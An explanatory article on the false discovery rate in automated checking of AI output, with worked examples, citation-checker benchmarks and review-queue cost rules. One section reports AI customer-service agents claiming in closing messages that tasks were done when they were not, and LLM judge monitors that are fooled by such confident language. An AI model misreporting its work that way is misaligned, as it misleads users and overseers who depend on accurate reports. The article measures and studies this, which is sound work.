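# Controlling the false discovery rate when checking many AI claims at once

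## What is the false discovery rate, and how does it differ from the error rate for a single claim?

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised when someone runs many tests at once. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) introduced it in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, and it later became a standard tool in genetics, where a single experiment can test thousands of genes. Automatic checking of AI output also involves many tests. A language model can produce thousands of factual claims, citations and reports of finished work in a day, and software that checks them one by one will misjudge some of them.

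Each checkable statement of that kind is a claim, and the checker is whatever judges it: a database, a sensor, an audit, a human reviewer or another model. A flag is the decision to treat a claim as false, and a flag on a true claim is a false accusation. The running example is a batch of 10,000 claims, of which 200 are false, so the base rate, or share of false claims, is 2%.

### A check as a hypothesis test

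A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the tester rejects only when the evidence against it is strong enough. For a checker, the null hypothesis is that a claim is true, and flagging the claim as false means rejecting that hypothesis. Statisticians call every rejection a "discovery", so a discovery here is a flagged claim, and a false discovery is a true claim that was flagged. If a claim is left unflagged, the checker did not find enough evidence against it, which does not mean the claim has been verified.

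*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) sets up hallucination detection in much the same way, where a hallucination is fluent but false output. Its null hypothesis is that a given prompt is not likely to make the model hallucinate. Its two measures of a detector are the probability that it raises an alarm on correct output and the probability that it raises one on a hallucination.

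The evidence against a claim is usually expressed as a p-value, a number between 0 and 1 defined so that, if the claim is true, the probability of getting a value at or below any level t is at most t. For example, a true claim has at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, simulated 100,000 comparisons between two groups that did not really differ. The p-values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, with 5% of them at or below 0.05. So a deployer (the organisation that runs the AI system) that flags every claim with a p-value of 0.05 or less will flag at most about 5% of the true ones.

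If a citation has a p-value of 0.03, at most 3% of genuine citations would look this bad or worse to the checker. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which gives the American Statistical Association's position, explicitly rejects reading a p-value as the probability that a claim is true, so this citation does not have a 3% chance of being genuine. That chance also depends on how many citations in the batch are fake and how often fake ones look this bad, neither of which the p-value measures.

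### The four outcomes and the error rates

Suppose the checker flags 5% of true claims and 80% of false ones. The example batch then splits, on average, as follows, labeled with the letters Benjamini and Hochberg used.

| | Unflagged | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | U = 9,310 | V = 490 (false accusations) | 9,800 |
| False claims | T = 40 (misses) | S = 160 (correct flags) | 200 |
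| All claims | 9,350 | R = 650 | m = 10,000 |

The deployer sees only the bottom row. Nobody knows how the 650 flags divide into 490 and 160 until somebody investigates them, which is why the deployer wants a statistical guarantee.

All the error rates come out of this table.

| Quantity | Definition | Example batch |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of true claims that the checker flags | 490 / 9,800 = 5% |
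| Detection rate | Share of false claims that the checker flags | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| Expected number of false accusations | E[V], the average of V over repeated batches | 490 |
| Family-wise error rate | P(V ≥ 1), the probability of at least one false accusation | Practically 100% |
| False discovery proportion (FDP) | V / max(R, 1) in one actual batch | 490 / 650 ≈ 75%, if the counts land on their averages |
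| False discovery rate (FDR) | E[V / max(R, 1)], the average FDP over repeated batches | About 75% |

The false positive rate is the per-claim error rate, which people usually have in mind when they call a checker "95% accurate" on true claims. It has the same numerator as the FDP but divides by the number of true claims instead of the number of flags. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, note that the false positive rate and the FDR "are often mistakenly equated". In the example batch, the false positive rate is 5% and the FDR is 75%.

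The max(R, 1) in the last two rows prevents division by zero when the checker flags nothing in a batch. The proportion is then zero, because there are no false flags. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the definition in exactly this form.

The FDR is the average of a ratio, so it differs slightly from 490/650, which is a ratio of averages. Storey and Tibshirani point out that the two are nearly equal when the number of tests is very large. If the checker's errors on different claims are independent, the FDP in the example has a standard deviation of only about one percentage point from batch to batch, so 75% is accurate enough for both here. The FDP would vary more if the errors clustered.

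The family-wise error rate, by contrast, rises with the number of claims. If a checker has a 5% false positive rate and its errors are independent, its chance of making at least one false accusation among m true claims is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^m, a formula given in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*. That chance is over 64% for 20 claims, over 99% for 100, and practically 100% for 9,800. The classical remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated probability by the number of tests. To keep the family-wise error rate at 5% over 10,000 claims, the deployer would flag only claims with p-values of 0.000005 or less.

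### Why the base rate matters so much

The 75% results from there being 49 true claims for every false one, and doesn't mean the checker is especially bad. Wrongly flagging 5% of the 9,800 true claims produces 490 flags, more than the 160 produced by catching 80% of the 200 false claims.

If the batch instead contains 3,000 false claims, the same checker wrongly flags 350 of the 7,000 true claims and correctly flags 2,400 of the false ones, so about 13% of its 2,750 flags are wrong. Flags therefore become less trustworthy as the AI system gets better. If a new version of the model cut the false claims from 3,000 to 200 and the deployer left the checker alone, the share of wrong flags would rise from 13% to 75%.

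Colquhoun works through nearly the same numbers for a test that screens for mild cognitive impairment. The test correctly clears 95% of people without the condition and detects 80% of those with it, and about 1% of the population has it. Of 10,000 people screened, 575 test positive, and 495 of them, or 86%, are healthy. He then applies the calculation to scientific experiments, with the usual significance cutoff of 0.05 and the same 80% detection rate. If a tenth of the effects that scientists test for are real, 36% of the positive results are wrong. If half are real, about 6% are wrong, which is close to the 5% that many people expect in every case.

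In that paper, Colquhoun uses "false discovery rate" to mean the probability that a positive result from a single test is wrong, and he sets multiple testing aside. Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, later conceded that the term might have been a mistake, because work on multiple comparisons uses it in a different context. He suggested that "false-positive rate" might have been better, but that is the usual name for the share of true claims that are flagged. A reader who meets either term in a report on an AI checker should check which denominator the rate uses.

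The share of flags that are wrong depends on the base rate and the quality of the checker, not on the size of the batch. A flag on a single claim, picked at random from the same stream, would have the same 75% probability of being wrong. A larger batch raises the family-wise error rate and the expected number of false accusations. If the batch were ten times as large, it would contain about 4,900 false accusations instead of 490, but the share of flags that are wrong would stay the same.

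So what would bring the share down? Catching more of the false claims hardly helps. Even a checker that caught all 200 would leave 490 wrong flags out of 690, or 71%. The false positive rate is where the leverage is. For wrong flags to make up 10% of the total, there can be only one for every nine correct ones, and 160 correct flags leave room for about 18 false accusations. Spread over 9,800 true claims, that is a false positive rate of roughly 0.18%, some 28 times lower than the original 5%. In general, for a target share q, a base rate b and a detection rate d:

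false positive rate = q / (1 − q) × b / (1 − b) × d

In the batch with 3,000 false claims, the same 10% target would allow a false positive rate of 3.8%. The two batches therefore need different cutoffs, and a deployer who does not know the base rate cannot calculate the right one from this formula alone.

The 0.18% is also somewhat optimistic, since it assumes that the checker still catches 80% of the false claims after the deployer has made it flag far fewer claims. Usually it will catch fewer. If it caught only 50%, it would make 100 correct flags and could make only 11 incorrect ones, so its false positive rate would have to be about 0.11%.

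The deployer can use the number of flags to estimate how many of them are wrong. At a false positive rate of 5%, checking 10,000 claims produces at most 500 wrong flags on average, even if every claim is true. That suggests that up to about 77% of the 650 actual flags are wrong, which is close to the real 75%. Geneticists have reasoned this way about their own results. In a yeast study that Storey and Tibshirani discuss, 507 genes passed one cutoff when 53 would have been expected to pass by chance, so perhaps a tenth of the findings were spurious. At a stricter cutoff, 205 genes passed, with 1 expected by chance.

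### Where the measure came from

Before 1995, the standard advice to anyone running many tests was to control the family-wise error rate. Benjamini and Hochberg observed that many researchers ignored this advice, and thought they had some reason to. Strict control greatly reduces power, the ability to detect real effects. In one of their simulations, where all 32 null hypotheses were false, the Bonferroni correction detected 42% of them on average. Their own procedure, which sets its cutoff from all the p-values together, detected 65%.

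They also argued that the protection is often unnecessary. It makes sense to guard against even one error when one would overturn the conclusion, as when a researcher picks a single winner from a set of new treatments, but often one error would not. In a screening of chemicals for possible drugs, for example, a few false leads do little harm, though too many would overload the next stage of testing. An error also matters less when there are more findings. Ten false accusations would discredit a checker that raised 20 flags but would hardly matter if it had raised 1,000. This is still the usual argument for controlling a proportion. *Multiple testing* (2026) introduces the FDP by remarking that people will often accept a small percentage of false positives in return for more power.

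The FDR can never exceed the family-wise error rate, because the FDP is at most 1 and is above zero only when there is at least one false accusation. Any procedure that controls the family-wise error rate at 5% therefore also keeps the FDR at or below 5%. If a batch contains no false claims, the two rates are equal, because any flag is then a false accusation and makes the FDP 1. In other batches they can differ widely. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the example of a procedure that returns 400 genes at an FDR of 5%. The 5% limits the expected fraction of false findings in such a list, but the chance of at least one mistake among the 400 may be much higher.

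Benjamini (2010), in *Discovering the false discovery rate*, recalls that the idea grew partly out of a 1989 paper by Branko Sorić. Sorić compared the expected number of false discoveries with the number of discoveries to warn that a large part of the discoveries might be wrong. Benjamini and Hochberg saw that limiting this proportion could be a goal. They submitted a first version of their paper in November 1989, but it took five years and three journals to get it accepted. Critics complained that the simulations, with 4 to 64 hypotheses, were unrealistically large. Attitudes changed when genetic studies began to test thousands of hypotheses in one experiment.

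## How many flags are false accusations in practice?

The 75% in the example batch follows from assumed error rates. Researchers have measured actual error rates for citation checking, because a reference is a definite claim that anyone can look up and language models often invent plausible ones. Conferences have started to screen for invented references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 ran an automated reference checker, rejected papers with confirmed fabrications and acknowledged a significant false-positive rate. It also cites an audit by the AI-detection company GPTZero, which found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at another conference, NeurIPS 2025. Such counts don't show how many genuine references a checker flagged, which can only be measured by running the checker on references whose status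 is already known.

### A benchmark for citation checkers

Kim and colleagues built a test set of 2,526 bibliography entries, of which 1,036 are valid and 1,490 are fabricated or wrong. Nearly all the valid entries come from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and describe papers from five large machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. An entry counted as valid only if its title appeared in at least two databases, its authors and venue were consistent, and its DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) worked, if it had one.

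Most of the false entries are altered copies of real ones. The researchers replaced a DOI with a dead one, swapped in another paper's authors, or changed a word or two of a title, so that "Attention Is All You Need" became "Attention Is All You Want". Language models invented other entries, and 108 came from real incidents. A later audit found 52 real papers among the entries labeled as fabricated, so the original labels included false accusations. When three language models judged those 52, with "uncertain" counted as a flag, their majority vote was right about only a third of them.

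The main results cover 1,119 of the entries and 13 independent checkers. One only tests whether the DOI works, and the other twelve are language models that judge each entry from memory. Their false positive rates run from 4.3% to 70.2%. More than half of the test entries are false, so the share of wrong flags in the test is a poor guide to the share at a conference. Kim and colleagues therefore recalculate it for a base rate of 2%, the same as in the example batch. With their measured rates, 10,000 references, 200 of them false, would produce the following on average.

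| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False accusations | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 95 | 490 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 181 | 1,509 | 89% |
| DOI test only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 44 | 421 | 91% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 167 | 4,028 | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 182 | 6,880 | 97% |

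The best independent checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of about 16%, and it misses half of the false references. GPT-5.1 has a precision of about 4%. The DOI test has the lowest false positive rate but ranks below Gemini because it catches so few false references. The ranking depends on the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate. DeepSeek-V3.2's ratio is only 1.3, so a reference it flags is barely more likely to be false (2.6%) than one picked at random (2%).

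Even a base rate of 2% may be too high. GPTZero's 53 papers are 1.1% of those accepted, and the share of references that are fabricated must be much lower, since a paper with one bad reference usually has many good ones. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) cites estimates by Zhao and colleagues that put this share in 2025 at 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv, 0.27% in the biomedical archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science. At a base rate of 0.5%, the precision of Claude Opus 4.7 falls from 10.7% to 2.9%, and that of GPT-5.1 falls to 1%. If 30% of the references were false, as might happen in a set already under suspicion, Opus's precision would be 72%.

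### Why database lookups raised false flags

Letting a model look references up instead of relying on memory can raise both its detection rate and its false positive rate. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 up to five database lookups per entry, its detection rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, and its false positive rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false positive rate more than tripled with a lookup tool, from 12.7% to 43.1%.

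The models wrongly flagged real references because they tended to flag any reference that was missing from even one database. No database covers everything, so a real paper is often missing from one of them, and each additional database checked adds another chance of a false flag. An offline database or an exceeded rate limit can also cause a false flag if the checker treats a failed lookup as a missing record.

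To isolate this, the researchers took the language model out and applied fixed rules to lookups in three databases:

| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if none has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The strictest rule cuts the false positive rate to a fifteenth, but it misses references that combine a real title with the wrong authors or venue. At a 2% base rate, still only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

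An average false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups of true claims. Across 18 checkers, the rate averaged 44% for genuine papers from the conference ICML and 9% for those from CVPR. None of the ICML entries had a DOI, while all of the CVPR entries did.

### The two-stage cascade

Kim and colleagues got their best results by using a language model only for entries that a rule-based program could not settle. The program, bibtex-updater, compares each entry with several databases. It flags contradictions between the entry and the record, but leaves the entry unresolved if the reference is missing from just one source. It settled 882 of the 1,119 entries and passed the other 237 to a language model with database access. When that model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two stages together detected 99.0% of the false entries at a false positive rate of 3.7%, with every entry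 that neither stage could resolve counted as flagged.

In the example batch, that would mean 198 correct flags and about 363 false accusations. This is far better than any of the independent checkers, but 65% of the flags would still be wrong.

Kim and colleagues call these figures an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and the benchmark's categories of error partly match the program's checks. The valid entries are also unusually easy for a program that searches databases to clear, because each one had to be confirmable in databases to get into the test. On a separate set of biomedical references, the cascade still detected 97.5% of the false entries, but its false positive rate was 18.9%. At a 2% base rate, about nine in ten of its flags on such references would be wrong.

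### How stable is a false positive rate?

A deployer might hope to measure a checker's false positive rate once and then rely on it. The benchmark gives three reasons not to.

Prompt wording can change the false positive rate a lot. The researchers tried four versions of the prompt on 150 entries. GPT-5.1 flagged 58.0% of genuine references under the default wording and 21.2% under a terse one, though its detection rate also fell, from 91.4% to 72.0%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a prompt that encouraged the answer "uncertain" lowered the false positive rate from 12.1% to 1.5%, but only 69 of the 150 entries were genuine, so 1.5% amounts to a single wrong flag. The ranking of the models hardly changed between prompts, so a benchmark like this can help a deployer choose a model, but the deployer still has to measure the false positive rate with its own prompt.

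The model behind a fixed name can change as well. Claude Opus 4.7 had a false positive rate of 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, with the same prompt, entries and settings.

False positives can also become more common when the claims fall outside what the model knows. Kim and colleagues assembled another 448 entries, including 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025. On these entries, the false positive rate of GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 14.6% to 76.3%. Both models tended to treat unfamiliar papers as fabricated. Their detection rates also rose, but mainly because they flagged almost everything.

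Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed almost no increase in false accusations on new papers. It isn't clear why. They may be better at judging unfamiliar papers, or their more recent training data may have included these ones. Reminding a model that its knowledge has a cutoff date did not solve the problem. With the reminder, GPT-5.1 made no false accusations among the new papers it still judged, but it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the new entries and 53% of the old ones, and someone would have to check all of those by other means.

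### When people check the flags by hand

Ready-made tools do no better. Badalova and Mayr ran five publicly available reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified every reference by hand and found 33 (32%) to be fabricated or otherwise problematic. Although that base rate is far higher than a conference would see, 49% to 69% of flags were wrong, depending on the tool. One tool, HalRef, flagged a larger share of the genuine references (75%) than of the problematic ones (73%). With the same error rates and a 2% base rate, 96% to 98% of each tool's flags would be wrong. The sample is small. Some of the errors came from misreading PDF files rather than misjudging references, but a deployer would face those errors too.

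*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), a larger audit, examined references in computing-education papers published since 2021. Its software matched references to publications in the ACM Digital Library, a large computing archive, and flagged 1,278 whose cited authors overlapped too little with the archive's record. In 450 cases the software had matched the reference to the wrong publication. In another 229 the printed reference was correct but the archive's data was wrong. A further 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 cited committee and working-group reports, which people cite in many different formats. Only 225 of the flags, or 18%, pointed to a substantive error in the author list. Most of those errors were omitted authors, which can easily be ordinary carelessness.

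The researchers then searched for fabrications among those 225 references and another 239 whose titles had no match in the search engine Semantic Scholar. They counted a candidate as fabricated only if repeated manual searches found no corresponding publication and the reference contained provably false information. Of the 464 candidates, they confirmed 3 fabricated references in papers from the field's 2025 Technical Symposium and 17 in papers from the 2026 symposium.

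The unconfirmed candidates may not all be false accusations. Some could be ruled out because they had a credible publication record, but others could remain unconfirmed because nothing in them was provably false. The audit therefore gives a minimum number of fabrications, and the false discovery proportion among the 464 candidates is unknown. A deployer that reviews its flags by hand will have the same problem unless it records "confirmed true" and "could not confirm" as separate outcomes.

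Whether a flag is a false accusation also depends on what the deployer means by a false claim. For example, a citation may name a real paper but the wrong conference. Kim and colleagues note that ICML 2026 told its reviewers not to count such cases as fabricated, while ICLR 2026 included references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". About a quarter of the false entries in their benchmark describe a real work inaccurately. When they rescored the checkers as if flags on those entries were false accusations, the cascade lost first place to bibtex-updater alone, because the cascade had flagged nearly all of them. The deployer therefore needs to settle the definition before measuring how many flags are false accusations.

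### Agents that report unfinished work as done

Some claims can't be looked up in a public database. For example, an AI agent that handles customer requests may report that it has issued a refund when it hasn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied such false reports in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The benchmark determines success by comparing the system's final state with the required one, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent wrote.

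The agents failed in 1,730 runs but claimed success in their closing message in 616 of them. Advani identified these false successes by searching for typical phrases, and the method agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures. Another 8,146 runs succeeded, so false successes made up about 7% of all successes, real and false, which is the base rate.

A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent finished the task. Advani tried five judge models with five prompts each and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the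 work was done, even though agents also use such language when the work is unfinished.

A much simpler detector, a small statistical classifier trained on the words and word pairs in the transcripts, did better. It reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data, but it depends heavily on the domain's vocabulary. When Advani trained detectors of this kind on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or vice versa, the AUROC fell below 0.7.

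When the detector flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, it catches 72% of the false successes with a precision of 50%. In 10,000 runs with about 700 false successes, it would make roughly 500 correct flags and 500 false accusations. Its false positive rate is a little over 5%, close to that of the checker in the example batch. A smaller share of its flags are wrong mainly because the base rate is 7% instead of 2%.

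Advani reports that the best judge, also flagging 10% of runs, catches only 13% of false successes but with a precision of 58%. That is higher than the detector's precision, but the two are not comparable because Advani tested the judges on a smaller, deliberately balanced sample. Flagging 10% of runs with 58% precision can catch 13% of the false successes only if about 45% of the runs are false successes, so random flagging would also have had a precision of about 45% on that sample. At the 7% base rate, the same judge would have a precision of only about 11%. The gap in detection rates is also misleading, because even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of such a sample could catch only about 22% of the false successes.

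The detector's own results show how much depends on the cutoff.

| Share of runs flagged | Detection rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 28% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 69% |

Moving from the first row to the last, the deployer would catch about 270 more false successes and make about 1,240 more false accusations per 10,000 runs.

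## When should a deployer limit the share of false flags rather than the error rate for each claim?

In the customer-service runs, loosening the cutoff from 5% to 20% of runs added about 4.6 false accusations for each extra false success caught. The looser cutoff is worth it only if missing a false success does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as wrongly flagging a real one. The choice of which error rate to limit also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and to whom.

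The false positive rate is the chance that a true claim is flagged, so it matters most to someone who has made one, such as a researcher whose genuine citation is checked. The FDR matters to someone who receives a list of flags and must decide how far to trust it. Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, describe the FDR as the probability that a flag picked at random from the list is wrong. The family-wise error rate suits a batch in which even one false accusation would be intolerable. A team with a fixed number of hours for reviewing flags needs to limit the expected number of false accusations, because its workload depends on their number, not their share of the flags.

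A deployer should limit the false discovery rate when people will use the flags as a list and the correct flags can make up for some wrong ones. If the main worry is how the system treats true claims, the false positive rate is the better target.

### The flagging rule for a single claim

Suppose the deployer knows the probability that a claim is true, given all the evidence about it. Flagging the claim has an expected cost of P(true) × the cost of a false accusation. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of P(false) × the cost of a miss. The deployer should therefore flag the claim when

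P(true) × cost of a false accusation ≤ P(false) × cost of a miss

Since P(false) is 1 − P(true), this simplifies to

P(true) ≤ 1 / (1 + ω)

where ω is the cost of a false accusation divided by the cost of a miss. If a false accusation costs nine times as much as a miss, the deployer should flag only claims that have at most a 10% chance of being true. If the costs are equal, the limit is 50%. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false accusation, it is 90%, and the deployer should flag many claims that are probably true.

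Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) use the same rule in *The edge of discovery* to show that the limit for a single flag is not a suitable target for the FDR. If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a miss, and one flag in a list of ten is wrong, that flag does as much harm as the nine correct flags prevent, so the deployer gains nothing by checking. A deployer content with an FDR of 10% must therefore be willing to accept single flags with a higher chance of being wrong, perhaps 20% or 30%.

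### Is any correction needed?

The rule does not include the size of the batch, and some writers have concluded that nobody should make a cutoff stricter just because there are many tests. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) credits the clearest statement of this objection to Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of *Epidemiology*. Rothman (1990) pointed out that, at a 5% cutoff, the probability of rejecting a correct null hypothesis is 5% whether a researcher tests one hypothesis or a billion. Many tests produce many errors simply because there are more chances to make one. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, he added that adjusting the cutoff makes researchers miss more real effects.

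Other critics objected that adjustment changes what a result means. According to *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (Perneger, 1998), the main weakness of adjustment is that the interpretation of one finding depends on how many other tests the researcher ran. Savitz and Olshan (1995), in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data*, called the whole concern about multiple comparisons unwarranted. A Bayesian, who starts from a prior probability and updates it on the evidence, can argue against adjustment from the flagging rule alone. If each claim has its own consequences and a well-calibrated probability, the deployer can decide each one separately. (Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the claims given a 10% chance of being true are true.) This view still has followers. Guidance from MPOG (2025), a hospital network that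 studies surgery and anaesthesia, suggests alternatives to adjusting p-values and cites a 2012 paper by Gelman, Hill and Yajima called *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*.

Rothman's arithmetic is right, and it is a good argument against applying the Bonferroni correction everywhere. If a batch grows tenfold with the same mix of claims, that correction makes the cutoff ten times stricter, although the flags are no less trustworthy. The argument is weaker against limiting the FDR, because an FDR target would give about the same cutoff in both batches. Also, Rothman's 5% is the chance that a true claim gets flagged. A reader can't use it alone to judge whether to believe a flag, and in the example batch three flags in four are wrong.

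He also argued that routine adjustment depends on a "universal null hypothesis", the idea that chance is the first explanation for everything a researcher observes. Frane replies that the Bonferroni correction does not depend on this assumption, because it limits the family-wise error rate even when only some null hypotheses are true.

The Bayesian argument is valid, but it depends on calibrated probabilities, which deployers usually lack. Kim and colleagues measured the average gap between each citation checker's stated confidence and its accuracy, and they consider the confidence unreliable when the gap is above 0.2. Eight of the 12 language models they tested had a larger gap than that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest, at 0.04.

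Even a good benchmark result does not carry over to a batch with a different base rate. About 54% of the references in that test were false. Suppose a perfectly calibrated checker gives one of them a 90% chance of being false. The odds are then 9 to 1, against 1.18 to 1 for a reference picked at random, so the evidence has multiplied the odds by about 7.6. In a batch where 2% of references are false, the starting odds are 1 to 49, and the same evidence raises the chance that the reference is false to only 13%. A deployer that relied on the 90% figure would flag this reference even if a false flag were nine times as bad as a missed false reference, although the reference is much more likely to be genuine.

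To correct the probability, the deployer needs the base rate, and the rest of the batch is often the best evidence for it. Xiang and colleagues note that Bayesian methods can learn this prior from the data if the cases are similar enough to analyse together. In that case, contrary to Perneger's objection, the other claims affect how the deployer should read a flag because they show how common false claims are.

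The dispute is also partly about whether to make yes-or-no decisions at all. In *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, Savitz and Olshan (1998) answered Thompson, a critic who held that researchers who use p-values should adjust them. Both sides agreed that researchers should seldom use hypothesis tests. An epidemiologist can follow that advice by reporting an estimate and leaving the conclusion to the reader, but a deployer that removes claims or sends them to reviewers has to choose a cutoff.

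### A good average can hide bad flags

Suppose 90 of 100 flags each have a 2% chance of being wrong, and the other ten each have an 82% chance. The expected number of false flags is 1.8 + 8.2 = 10, so the list meets an FDR target of 10%. But anyone who acts on a flag with an 82% chance of being wrong will probably be acting against a true claim.

If a false flag does nine times as much harm as a miss, the 90 good flags prevent 88.2 misses and do harm equal to 16.2 misses, a net gain of 72. The ten bad flags prevent 1.8 misses and do harm equal to 73.8, a net loss of 72. Dropping those ten would raise the deployer's overall gain from zero to 72, but the deployer couldn't tell this from the FDR alone.

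The local false discovery rate is the probability that one particular flagged claim is true, given the evidence about it. If the evidence is a p-value of t, and the p-values of true claims are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then

local false discovery rate at t = π₀ / f(t)

Here π₀ is the share of claims that are true, and f(t) is the density of all the p-values at t, or how crowded they are there compared with an even spread. In the example batch, any interval of p-values 0.001 wide contains about 10 true claims. Suppose 64 claims have p-values up to 0.001, and another 25 have p-values between 0.001 and 0.002. About 15% of the first group and 40% of the second are true. A deployer that flagged both groups would have an FDR of about 22%, but the flags nearest the cutoff would be wrong almost twice as often.

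This estimate treats claims with similar p-values as interchangeable. Xiang and colleagues caution that it may not match the judgement of someone who knows more about a particular claim. For instance, a librarian who recognises a flagged book should not put its chance of being genuine at 40%.

Statistical software often attaches a q-value to each result, which is the lowest FDR level at which the result would still make the list. The q-value describes all the results at least as strong as that one, including stronger ones that are less likely to be wrong, so reading it as the chance that this particular result is wrong understates the risk. Xiang and colleagues simulated 3,000 tests, 150 of them with a real effect, and found that when the q-value was 25%, the chance of error was around 50%.

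The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits only the average share of false flags, so its weakest flag, the one with the largest p-value, can be wrong much more often without breaking that limit. Soloff and colleagues reran simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper and found settings in which the procedure kept the FDR below 5% while its weakest flag was wrong more than 30% of the time. In a simulation of 64 tests, where a quarter of the effects were real on average, the weakest flag was more likely wrong than right when the procedure was set to 20%.

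The support line procedure instead limits the probability that the last flag is wrong. The deployer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, chooses a level ℓ, and calculates ℓk/m − p₍ₖ₎ for each rank k, where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value. The deployer then flags every claim up to the rank where this difference is largest, or none if the difference is never positive. For 10,000 claims and a level of 10%, each additional flag adds 0.00001 to the difference and subtracts the increase in the p-value. The p-values of true claims are on average about 0.0001 apart. Additional flags therefore tend to increase the difference only while the p-values are at least about ten times as close together as they would be for true claims alone. At the point where they are ten times as close, roughly nine in ten claims are false.

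The probability that the last flag is wrong is then exactly π₀ℓ, or 9.8% in the example batch. This result requires the p-values to be independent and, for true claims, evenly spread, which is stricter than the usual definition of a p-value. The last flag is also the one most likely to be wrong only if smaller p-values are always stronger evidence that a claim is false. In simulations by Soloff and colleagues, the probability rose above the target when the p-values depended on one another. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates some forms of dependence, so a deployer that switches to the support line gets a more relevant guarantee that holds under narrower conditions.

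A deployer also can't get the same result by simply running Benjamini–Hochberg at a lower level. Soloff and colleagues show that some level would always give roughly the right cutoff, but that level depends on how well the checker separates true from false claims. With a very good checker, most flags are far more likely to be correct than the weakest one, so the right FDR level is far below the limit for a single flag. With a poor checker, it is closer to that limit.

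### What a stricter cutoff misses

To compare the options in the example batch, suppose the checker gives every claim a suspicion score. The scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of the same width, with the curve for false claims centred about 2.5 standard deviations higher. One cutoff reproduces the original 5% false positive rate and 80% detection rate, and the curves determine both rates at every other cutoff. Real scores will differ, especially at the extremes, so the table shows only the general pattern.

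| How the deployer sets the cutoff | False positive rate | False accusations | False claims caught | False claims missed | Share of flags that are wrong | Chance that a flag at the cutoff is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 5% of true claims | 5% | 490 | 160 | 40 | 75% | 95% |
| A miss costs 9 times as much | 2.7% | 266 | 143 | 57 | 65% | 90% |
| Equal costs | 0.25% | 24 | 75 | 125 | 25% | 50% |
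| FDR of 10% | 0.05% | 5 | 41 | 159 | 10% | 22% |
| A false accusation costs 9 times as much | 0.01% | 1 | 23 | 177 | 5% | 10% |
| Family-wise error rate of 5% (Bonferroni) | 0.0005% | 0.05 | 5 | 195 | 1% | 2% |

With this checker, keeping the FDR to 10% means missing about 80% of the false claims. The original 5% cutoff makes sense only if missing a false claim is about 18 times as bad as flagging a true one, because a flag at that cutoff is 95% likely to be wrong.

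### A human review queue

A false flag in a review queue wastes little more than the reviewer's time, provided that nothing happens to the claim in the meantime. Correct flags take up time too, so the flagging rule changes slightly. A claim is worth reviewing if P(false) × the loss from missing a false claim is at least the value of the time a review takes.

If reviewers' time is fixed, the deployer can send them the most suspicious claims until that time runs out. If they can handle 100 claims from the example batch, they will find about 75 false ones and miss 125, as in the row for equal costs. The expected number of false accusations, which is the false positive rate times the number of true claims, is useful for planning staffing. Kim and colleagues also conclude that the false positive rate determines the review effort. If the daily volume grew tenfold and the team still had time for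 only about 25 wasted reviews, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.25% to 0.025%, even if the FDR was already acceptable. The Bonferroni correction similarly divides the allowed number of false accusations by the number of claims. Frane points out that it limits the expected number of false accusations as well as the family-wise error rate, and a review team can apply it with 25 in place of 0.05.

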